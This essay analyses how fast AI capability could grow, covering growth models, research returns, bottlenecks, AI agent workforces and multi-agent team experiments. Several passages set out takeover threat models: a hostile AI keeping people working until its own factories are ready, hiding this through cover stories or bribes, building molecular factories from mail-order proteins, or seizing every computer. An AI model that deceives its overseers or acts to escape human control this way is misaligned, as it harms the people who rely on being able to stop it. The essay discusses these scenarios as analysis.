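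Some knowledge is also missing from anything a model could read. Hanson noted in 2008 that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve their quality, and Timothy Lee made a similar point about the workers in Taiwan's chip factories. An AI would have to learn this in the factory, through sensors, robots or the people who work there. Once one copy had learned it, though, the others could have the same skill without an apprenticeship.

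Copies of an AI need computers to run on, and those have to be manufactured. Yudkowsky and Soares say that more computers can be built "at the speed of industry", so industry limits how quickly copies can be added. They argue that an AI can use human industry for as long as it needs to. It could take over existing machines, use robots to build better robot factories, or order biological parts from existing laboratories, until it no longer needed people.

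Vinding points out that large technology companies, however capable, each make up a tiny part of the world economy and are "entirely dependent upon" it. An AI would also depend on the world economy, because its equipment wears out. Chips fail, turbines need new blades and robots need new bearings. The AI would probably lose its electricity first. If 5 per cent of a data centre's chips failed each year, more than half would still work after 13 years, but a gas-fired power station can stop within days if nobody delivers fuel.

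The objection is strong against an AI that gets rid of its human suppliers before it can replace them. It is much weaker while people keep working, which they have good reason to do as long as someone pays them. An industry can also grow faster than the economy it depends on. If an AI industry accounted for 0.1 per cent of world output and grew by 50 per cent a year while total output grew by 3 per cent, it would take about 12 years to reach 10 per cent of world output, and AI's abilities could change a great deal in that time. Vinding's argument implies a tight limit only once the industry is a large part of the economy, because from then on it can't keep growing at that pace unless the whole economy speeds up.

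Yudkowsky has long suspected that an AI could do without ordinary industry. In his scenario, it designs proteins, emails the DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes the proteins within days, and uses them to build molecular factories. Hanson answered in 2008 that it "might take more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world". Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, are already general-purpose factories that can reproduce themselves.

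One step in this scenario has since become possible. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold could accurately predict the shapes of most single proteins, which Yudkowsky had treated as a gateway to molecular manufacturing. Six years later, nobody has built the factories. This suggests that the remaining steps are much harder than predicting a protein's shape, though it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had a far more capable AI in mind.

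### The least intelligent species that could do it

The same human history can support the opposite conclusion. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. Culture changes much faster than intelligence evolves, so the first species clever enough to build a civilisation would have done so before it could evolve much further. Intelligence far above the human level might therefore be possible, and an AI only somewhat more capable than people could make a large difference.

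Evolution had little time to make major changes to the human brain between the first farms and the first computers. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene giving its carriers a 3 per cent advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. At 25 years per generation, that is roughly 22,000 years, nearly twice as long as people have been farming. Genes with stronger effects can spread faster.

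However, being near the minimum doesn't determine what each further gain in intelligence would bring. On that question, people who share Bostrom's view usually compare humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet humans build rockets and chimpanzees don't. Yudkowsky told Hanson that this "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, but allowed that many smaller changes could have added up to the same result.

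Vinding attributes human achievements mostly to culture and population size. In his view, the great leap happened between early and modern humans, over thousands of years in which brains changed little. Chimpanzees even do better than people on some tests of short-term memory.

Each side has evidence that the other has to accept. People had modern brains long before they had computers, so a human brain isn't enough to build a computer. Scientists have raised young chimpanzees in human homes and taught some of them signs, but none learned to read a physics textbook, so exposure to human culture isn't enough either. Since both were necessary, nobody can say how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees each one explains, or use that gap to estimate how much extra intelligence would add for a system that already has human culture.

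Vinding uses chess, where ability can be measured more cleanly, to argue that the range of human ability is wide. On a rating scale based on players' results, a novice rates around 800, while Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882. Computers took more than four decades to progress from beating novices to beating Kasparov in 1997, and they needed about a million times as much computing power. That is about 20 doublings, so ratings rose roughly 100 points per doubling, partly because programs improved. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate around 3,600, only about 700 points above Carlsen's record. If other abilities resemble chess, the best humans are already fairly close to the limit, and even small gains require much more computing power.

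Engineering problems may not resemble chess, where perfect play can't do better than a draw against an opponent who makes no serious mistakes. That limits how far any chess player can pull ahead, and engineering has no obvious equivalent. Some improvements also come from better methods rather than more hardware. In 1977, the inventors of a new code challenged readers to factor a 129-digit number, which they expected to take quadrillions of years. Volunteers with about 1,600 computers finished it in 1994, largely because mathematicians had found faster ways to factor large numbers.

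Another argument is that the human leap was a one-off. Chimpanzees already had excellent vision, movement and social skills but could hardly use symbols, and filling that single gap in a highly developed brain could have had an enormous effect. AI developers have worked on every promising ability at once, so on this view no such gap remains. If one did turn up, rival companies could copy the solution, which chimpanzees could not do. The point about copying is sound, and Hanson makes it too. But AI systems are still very uneven, with far more book knowledge than any person and much less skill at manual work, so it is too early to rule out a similar gap.

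### When growth starts and how fast it goes

People in this dispute often treat a condition for starting a process as if it determined the process's speed. Yudkowsky introduces the difference with the first nuclear reactor, though he warns against taking it as an analogy for AI. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor at the University of Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Every burst of neutrons died away until k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to, rose above 1, after which the number of neutrons kept growing.

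That threshold decided whether the reaction would sustain itself. Its speed depended on how far k was above 1 and on how long each round took:

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln k

where T is the average length of a round. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, which means about 1,155 rounds per doubling. A small fraction of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, which stretched the average round to about a tenth of a second, so the reaction doubled every two minutes and the team could shut it down safely. With the same k from the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Two reactors can therefore cross the same threshold by the same margin and still grow at rates that differ more than a thousandfold.

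A similar calculation shows what copying could change. Suppose that each round of investment in a research workforce makes it 1.5 times as large. If a round takes 25 years, about the time needed to raise and train an engineer, the workforce doubles every 43 years. If it takes three months because the new workers are copies, the workforce doubles every five months. But if each round has to wait three years for a new chip factory, doubling takes about five years. All these workforces could have the same minimum size. Their growth rates differ because the slowest step in the cycle takes a different amount of time in each case, and we couldn't identify that step from the minimum population, even if someone could measure it exactly.

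Newcomers usually don't have to meet the conditions that the pioneers faced, which is another weakness in the argument from human history. Israel, which had fewer than two million people, completed a computer in 1955 because it could use American plans and foreign vacuum tubes. An AI that starts work in a data centre has an even bigger head start, because its computers are already running.

AI may have its own threshold for self-improvement. Yudkowsky points out that a mouse would do no better than chance at redesigning mice, so an AI might be unable to improve itself until it is good enough at computer science. He thinks a fast machine that could run many lines of thought at the level of the great mathematician John von Neumann would surely be enough, if self-improvement is possible at all. His best guess is that the threshold lies somewhere between the two. This threshold depends on the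 AI's abilities and has no obvious connection with how many people it took to build the first computer.

Showing that a particular threshold doesn't apply to AI removes one reason to expect a slow takeoff, but it doesn't make a fast one likely, because AI research could still run short of chips, electricity or good ideas. Researchers can use growth models to estimate how much those shortages would slow progress, but they have to assume how easily AI can work around them.

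### An AI without human industry

One version of the original claim still holds, because an AI cut off from human industry would need something like an industrial civilisation of its own. It could be cut off if people refused to supply it, a war destroyed the factories, or the AI killed the workers. It would have to meet the thresholds for producing and maintaining computers, though not the one for inventing them, and robots would have to do the mining, refining, chipmaking and repairs.

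Robots would be easier to train than people, since one robot's training could be copied to all the others, but copying would not reduce the size of the equipment they need. Hanson points out that in plants that process bulk materials, output tends to grow with volume and the cost of machinery with surface area, so cost rises as the two-thirds power of output. A plant with a thousandth of the output therefore costs about a hundredth as much to build, which makes each unit of capacity ten times as expensive. A small, isolated AI economy would face these higher costs in many of its plants at once, and some machines, such as those that print chips, are hardly available in small sizes.

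Nobody knows how small such an economy could be. Cotra and Lee disagree over whether an AI-run economy would still need thousands or tens of millions of human workers shortly before it became self-sufficient. Apart from any effect on how fast AI's abilities grow, the requirement would determine how long AI had to rely on people, and so how long people could stop it by withdrawing their labour or switching off the power. An AI that meant them harm would have a reason to keep them working until its own factories were ready. Hanson thought it would struggle to build those factories unnoticed if manufacturing remained spread across many places. Yudkowsky thought a clever enough AI could make up a cover story or pay bribes.

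## Growth models of AI takeoff

If AI progress depends on a whole civilisation, that dependence should appear in the equations economists use to model takeoff. It could be a threshold, such as a minimum amount of hardware for an AI project, or a limit that only slows progress.

### Two projects that start at the same size

In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace compares two imaginary projects that each start out a tenth as large as the rest of the world and grow at the same rate at first. One supplies all its own inputs, while the other gets most of its improvements from outside. Google is an extreme case of the second kind, since a 10 per cent faster search engine speeds up its own work by only about 0.05 per cent.

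A pair of equations with invented numbers shows how the two projects diverge. Let x be the size of the project, with the rest of the world equal to 1 and time in years:

self-supplied project: growth rate of x = x

world-supplied project: growth rate of x = (1 + x)/11

Both projects grow by 10 per cent a year when x is 0.1. The self-supplied project is as large as the world after 9 years and infinitely large after 10. The world-supplied project takes about 19 years to match the world and 26 to become infinite. It grows more slowly because the outside help, which provides most of its inputs, doesn't increase as the project grows.

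The world-supplied project reaches crossover when x is 1, because it then does half the work of improving itself. By then its growth rate has risen smoothly from 10 to 18 per cent, and it keeps rising with no sudden change at crossover.

The comparison also makes the large assumption that a project a tenth the size of the world can supply everything it needs. People who think AI needs a civilisation reject this assumption. Grace has trouble imagining such self-sufficiency even for a Google that drove its employees' cars, organised their thoughts and planned their meals.

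Grace also looked for evidence that extra funding speeds up research, since Bostrom expects funding for AI to rise sharply once it nears the human level. Government spending on renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but the measures of technical progress she found responded surprisingly little. She did not study this single example closely, but it suggests that the amount of effort can be a poor guide to the speed of progress.

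### AI research on fixed hardware

Charles Jones's research equation, dA/dt = g R^ψ A^φ, can also describe AI systems that do AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the usual method. A now stands for the efficiency of AI software. If the amount of hardware, H, stays the same, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort R equals H times A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives

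growth rate of A = g H^ψ A^(ψ−β)

where β is 1 − φ and measures the drag from problems getting harder. Growth speeds up if ψ is larger than β, and slows down if it is smaller.

Suppose that ψ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which raises the growth rate by 52 per cent. But the remaining problems are harder, which cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent. Together, these effects raise it by about 7 per cent, so the next doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. If β is 0.7 instead, harder problems cut the growth rate by 38 per cent, and the next doubling takes about 7 per cent longer.

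| | ψ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | ψ = 0.6, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year |
| First three doublings | 2.8 years | 3.2 years |
| First ten doublings | 7.5 years | 14 years |
| Efficiency after 15 years | Infinite | About 1,500 times the start |

The two cases look much the same for the first few years, so early progress would hardly show which one applied.

Hardware enters this equation only as a multiplier. A project with a tenth of the hardware improves its software about a quarter as fast, and one with a thousandth improves it about 1/63 as fast. If ψ is larger than β, even the smallest project accelerates eventually. The threshold in the model therefore depends on how research responds to effort, and there is no minimum amount of hardware or number of people.

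Ord points out that the AI researchers in this model become more numerous but no more intelligent, so he regards the result as something of a lower bound on what AI could do. The model also assumes that AI researchers need only hardware to run on.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The returns to research effort, ψ/(1−φ), exceed 1 exactly when ψ exceeds β. When research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, these returns equal the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort, so researchers can estimate them without knowing ψ or φ separately.

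*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. It assumes that research effort triples each year, because the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Combining this assumption with several estimates of how fast algorithms improve gives very different returns to research effort.

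| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold estimate, which puts the returns exactly at the dividing line. The other rows don't all measure the same thing, and effort may have grown at a different rate in the years they cover. Cunningham and colleagues don't know how AI companies divide their research budgets, or how much the companies spend on running AI models for research. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold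 a year, the same progress in algorithms implies lower returns.

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that each doubling of total past spending on software research led to about 1.25 doublings in the efficiency of AI software, though he called the data on software spending shaky. For hardware research, he estimated about five doublings in computing power per dollar. The hardware figure is much higher because chips improved enormously while spending on chip research grew slowly.

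More precise data would still leave some uncertainty. Ord shows that we can't determine from returns measured over a limited period whether growth will explode, because returns may change later. For example, an AI could make rapid progress until it had found most of the easy improvements, and then slow down.

### Inputs that AI labour cannot replace

More AI researchers may be of little use if they all have to wait for something else. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. If it is 0.5 and one input becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to the other, firms cut their use of it relative to the other by only 0.5 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, output is

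Y = 2 / (1/L + 1/Z)

where L is AI labour and Z is an input whose quantity is fixed. If both start at 1, output is also 1. Ten times as much AI labour raises output to 1.82, and an unlimited amount raises it only to 2.

The limit depends on the elasticity and on the weight of the fixed input, which is its share of spending at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Most that output can rise, if the fixed input's weight is 50% | If its weight is 10% |
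|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

A bottleneck can also stop growth from accelerating. In the accelerating case above, ψ was 0.6 and β was 0.5. With the equation for Y, a 1 per cent increase in AI labour adds only half a per cent to research effort at the start, so ψ is effectively 0.3. This is less than β, so growth slows from the beginning.

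This bottleneck limits how much even unlimited AI labour can produce, and doubling the fixed input doubles that limit. If the fixed input comes from the rest of the economy, a larger civilisation lets AI research go faster, but there is no size below which the research can't happen.

The same reasoning applies when AI can do only some of the tasks in a job. In Davidson's model, automating half of all tasks at least doubles output, because people can focus on the other half. With his best guess for the elasticity, abundant AI labour raises output at most eightfold. Automating three-quarters of tasks raises output between 4 and 64 times. Benjamin Jones (2025) similarly finds that the gain to research depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

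### Whether hardware, people or industry is the bottleneck

Computing power for experiments is the most obvious candidate for a bottleneck, because researchers usually have to train a model to see whether a new training idea works. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. The estimate shows that experiments use a lot of computing power, but not whether better-chosen ones could replace many of them. A study of how easily AI companies substitute researchers for computing power reached no clear conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, and how much faster with twice the computing power.

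Hardware may also determine whether a better algorithm is any use. There is evidence that many of the past decade's improvements in algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. This equation does contain a minimum scale, because an algorithm of quality 1,000 needs a T of 1,000 before it shows its full value. If AI is like this, a project that finds excellent algorithms still has to wait for more chips.

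They answer that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected training runs to keep growing. With a fixed amount of hardware, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions data, as well as computing power, as a limit that could slow software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most progress in algorithms is progress in choosing and producing data. They think that filtering existing text better gives a one-off gain, but that AI systems might be able to produce large numbers of new training exercises.

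A large workforce is useful only if there is enough separate work for it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that the usual growth models ignore this limit. In those models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand or a trillion already, which is implausible if discoveries have to be made in order. The article concludes that automating research would probably still produce a technological explosion.

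The supporting economy could be the fixed input, as Vinding expects. Davidson made what he called a wild guess that unlimited human-level AI, with no additional machines or buildings, would raise world output about sixfold but speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. If he is roughly right, an AI industry could design much better chips long before it transformed the rest of the economy, although it would still need factories to make the chips.

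Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, because a task that only people can do stops being a bottleneck once AI can do it. They also model how progress in one field helps others and how higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on AI trends, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of other research leads to infinite growth within six years. This reply is strong against bottlenecks that consist of human work, but weaker against delays that no amount of labour can shorten, such as the time an experiment takes to run.

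### How long each round takes

Most of these equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI company improves its models in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*, the quantity that determined how quickly the reaction in Fermi's reactor grew. He finds that AI capability can become infinite in a finite time only if rounds get shorter without limit, because a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

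The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed an example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI does all the work of improving them. After one doubling the AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times as fast after four years. They then become 16 times faster every year, which is slower than in Solomonoff's example but still far faster than any growth people have experienced.

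Ord thinks a lower limit on generation time is very likely. Redesigning the software tools around a model might take seconds, a new method of initial training takes months, and a successor to today's EUV machines could take decades. He thinks the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements unless slower ones also made progress. On one path he considers plausible, growth speeds up as AI replaces human researchers, then settles at a fast but constant rate, and finally levels off.

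*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an online essay from the time of GPT-4, used training time to argue against a takeoff within days. It estimated that all the world's high-end AI chips could do about 10²⁶ operations a day. If training a human-level model took 10²⁶ operations and training a model at the next level took ten times as many, the next-level model would take ten days to train, even for an AI that controlled all of those chips.

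These figures are out of date. If the supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues report, it would be about 36 times larger after three years, and the same step would take about seven hours. But no project controls all the world's chips, and nobody knows how much computing power the step would need. The essay's more durable point is that AI has to train each successor before it can benefit from the improvement. Like Ord's limit on generation time, this requirement affects how fast AI can progress but doesn't imply a minimum population.

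### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to put many of these effects together and simulate the whole takeoff, from 20 per cent to full automation of cognitive tasks. It measures progress in *effective compute*:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Doubling any of the three doubles the effective compute of the largest training run. Davidson's best guess was that automating all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20 per cent of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

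He first estimated how long people would need to increase effective compute 10,000-fold without help from AI. At a growth rate of about tenfold every two years, this would take eight years. A more careful estimate with additional bottlenecks gave about 12 years. Adding the work that AI systems could do on software, hardware and the wider economy cut this to five years. When he ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years, and the middle 80 per cent of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. He expected going from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than a year.

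Some of Davidson's assumptions now look cautious. He assumed that software efficiency would double every 2.5 years at the pace of the time. Later estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithms improve about threefold a year, while the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year. If both trends continued, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold in about three and a half years, even without a speed-up from AI. That doesn't confirm Davidson's three-year median, because the 10,000-fold gap is still a guess and his model leaves out data and many delays in training and using AI.

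Davidson's model has thresholds, because AI can't do a task until it has been trained with enough effective compute. His best guess was that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020, about 300 billion times as many as the largest training run when he wrote. Only a large economy could pay for anything near that. But better software lowers the requirement, and each task has its own threshold, so the share of tasks that AI can do rises gradually. The model also has a threshold at which investors "wake up" and spend much more, which Davidson put at the point where AI could automate 6 per cent of tasks.

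Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, works similarly. Investment in chips and software research increases effective compute, which lets AI automate a larger share of tasks, and the resulting growth pays for further investment. The main difference is that investors in GATE decide how much to spend by weighing future gains against what people could consume today. Expanding very quickly also costs extra, which limits the speed of growth but doesn't require the economy to be a minimum size.

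### Forethought on software, chips and robots

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. AI could write better software for existing chips, design better chips, or help build more chip factories. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production.

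These odds are judgements, but they matter to whether AI needs a civilisation, because improving software requires little from the rest of the economy beyond electricity and working computers, while building more chip factories requires most of the supply chain. Forethought gives the best odds to the process that depends most on industry and is probably the slowest. If software alone can't sustain acceleration, AI progress could still speed up, but only as fast as people or robots can build factories.

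Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models improvements in AI software with hardware held constant, so the computing power for experiments is fixed and can become a bottleneck. AI research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. The model assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. Its limits again slow progress gradually, and it includes no minimum population.

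Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how growth in physical production could accelerate as robots and factories build more of themselves. Forethought expects this industrial explosion to start after AI research has begun to accelerate, because physical tasks are harder to automate than cognitive ones. It also expects slower growth at first, partly because companies can copy a trained model immediately but would need years to build millions of robots. In the first stage, AI would direct human workers. Better instructions, better-run firms and office workers moving to manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and, much later, tiny machines might replace the robots.

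Forethought roughly estimates how quickly robots and factories could double in number. American manufacturing uses about two dollars' worth of buildings and machines to produce one dollar of output a year, so it would take about two years to reproduce them. Good AI management and factories that run day and night might cut this to a year or less.

The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. New factories also cost money and take time to build. Allowing for that and for savings on human planning and design, Forethought again estimates a doubling time of about a year. By comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

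Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought guesses from the record of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the number of robots would rise from 100,000 to 100 trillion in about six years. Roughly 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power that many robots. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, the increase would take about ten years. Forethought suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

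The calculation assumes that every necessary kind of equipment gets cheaper at a similar rate. Forethought warns that one slow item could hold back everything else, and chipmaking has several plausible candidates, such as the mirrors in EUV machines. The comparison with animals is also doubtful, because animals grow from food that other organisms have already made, while robots need refined metals, motors and chips.

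Forethought's industrial explosion has something close to a minimum scale. One robot probably couldn't copy itself, so growth without human workers can't begin until a group of factories can make every part of every machine they use. The model starts after AI has met that requirement and doesn't estimate how many factories it takes, so it leaves open whether a self-sufficient robot economy would be the size of a city or a continent.

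### Whether AI progress is already sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves AI research enough for progress to speed up without extra staff or computing power. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find still better algorithms. Progress speeds up by itself if

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

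Each factor measures the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI models. Making algorithms ten times as efficient raises a model's score by about 15 points. If returns to research are 1, progress accelerates only if those 15 points increase research effort at least tenfold, which they express as a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

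The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Even this is probably too high, since Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, and faster engineers don't speed up the experiments. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point over the same range.

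The conclusion depends on the estimate of returns. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while research effort triples, the returns are about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7 per cent a point. The engineers' 9 per cent would then be enough, but METR's figures still wouldn't be. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

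Their condition is a threshold for the strength of feedback, and AI progress could cross it and later fall back below it. Suppose AI can improve only some of a model's algorithms. If one piece of software already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double that speed, and further progress then depends on parts that AI is worse at improving. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They also think AI progress might accelerate first on tasks whose answers computers can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, and be much slower on other work.

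The model also includes the rest of the economy. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, so AI progress could keep accelerating even if better algorithms alone were not enough. That acceleration would then depend on builders, power companies and local politics. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

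The most uncertain number in the calculation is how much each gain in AI capability adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for it, because survey respondents report how much AI helps them in total rather than how much one model adds over the last. They would like AI companies to run randomised trials in which some researchers get a more capable model than others.

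## What AI workforces have done so far

Growth models usually count each copy of an AI system as one more researcher. AI companies now run enough copies to test how well that assumption holds, at least for work done on computers.

### Counting copies

Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, estimated how many human-level minds the world's computers could run if AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does. She put the world's hardware at roughly 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second, and the median estimate for one brain was 10¹⁸. On those figures, an AI that seized every computer on Earth would gain between 200 and 1,500 minds, about as many as a large company employs. On the lowest estimate for a brain, the hardware could run as many as 50 million minds, and on the highest it could not run even one.

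Yudkowsky and Soares guess on If Anyone Builds It that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. If each had needed 10¹⁸ operations a second, Grace's median estimate for a brain, OpenAI would have required about 200 million of the accelerators then in common use, far more than existed. So a copy of GPT-5 uses much less computing power than that estimate, either because it is more efficient than a brain or because it does less. The number of copies can also grow quickly. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, hardware that runs 200,000 copies would grow enough to run two million in about two years.

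Most copies of GPT-5 answered unrelated questions from customers, so they were hardly a workforce. The *agents* that Anthropic uses internally are closer to one. Agents are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

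Even so, an agent is a poor unit for comparing AI with human staff. One agent can start several others for parts of a job and shut them down minutes later, so the number of agents depends partly on how a programmer divides up the work. Some agents write code much faster than any person, while others wait hours for an experiment to finish. Anthropic's monitoring software checked more than a billion agent decisions in August. If 30,000 agents made all of them, each made one about every 80 seconds, but that rate doesn't measure how much useful work they did.

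OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every eight-hour day that a person worked, up from less than one before June. That is about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running round the clock for each researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

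### One agent or a team

More copies could help by working in parallel, checking one another's results or specialising, as people do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the second, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. The single agent and every team had the same tools and the same total amount of computing, which the agents in a team had to share. The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks.

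| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative, so +81% means the success rate in financial analysis rose from 35 to 63 per cent. Averaged over all tasks and teams, working together made almost no difference.

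Whether a team helped depended mostly on whether the work could be split naturally into separate parts. In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's official filings while others looked at news and operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and make the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although any agent could check both instantly, and only the third agent did necessary work.

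Kim and colleagues also suggest that a team rarely helps once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. If so, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve, though companies may give the models harder tasks. The evidence for this rule is moderate. The rule fitted 94 per cent of the cases in the software and command-line tests, but the statistical link between team size and a high starting score became uncertain when Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six sets of tasks.

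A fixed budget might have put the teams at a disadvantage. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead let each team use as much computing as its design required, within certain step limits. They gave the same 3,302 problems in mathematics, reading, programming and other subjects to a single agent and to six team designs, three times each. All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

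The single agent got 76.7 per cent right. One team design got 79.7 per cent, using 27 per cent more *tokens*, the pieces of words that language models read and write. The other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 percentage points lower than the single agent. Three of those used fewer tokens, which may partly explain their results, but the design that used the most, 4.3 times as many as the single agent, also scored lower. It scored 85 per cent on following detailed instructions, against the single agent's 63, but only 4 per cent on competition mathematics, against 49.

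Discussion sometimes made answers worse. In a sample of 371 school mathematics problems, the most expensive team changed 36 answers from right to wrong and only six from wrong to right. Teams did better in a separate test of searching for information and inspecting files, where one design solved 47 per cent of the tasks, against 38 per cent for a single agent, and used about 28 per cent fewer tokens. But Fu and colleagues ran that test only once, and the design that had won the main comparison fell slightly behind.

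*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), cited in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), reports a similar result for questions that require several steps of reasoning, again with equal budgets. Kim and Fu tested models that are at least about a year old, and newer ones may cooperate better. Still, the experiments are evidence against estimating a group's output by multiplying one agent's output by the number of agents.

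### Coordination in larger groups

The software engineer Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. One reason is that a group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 100 people form 4,950.

Kim and colleagues found that communication among AI agents also grows faster than their number. Compared with a single agent, teams needed between 58 and 515 per cent more rounds of reasoning. Kim and colleagues fitted the equation

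T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

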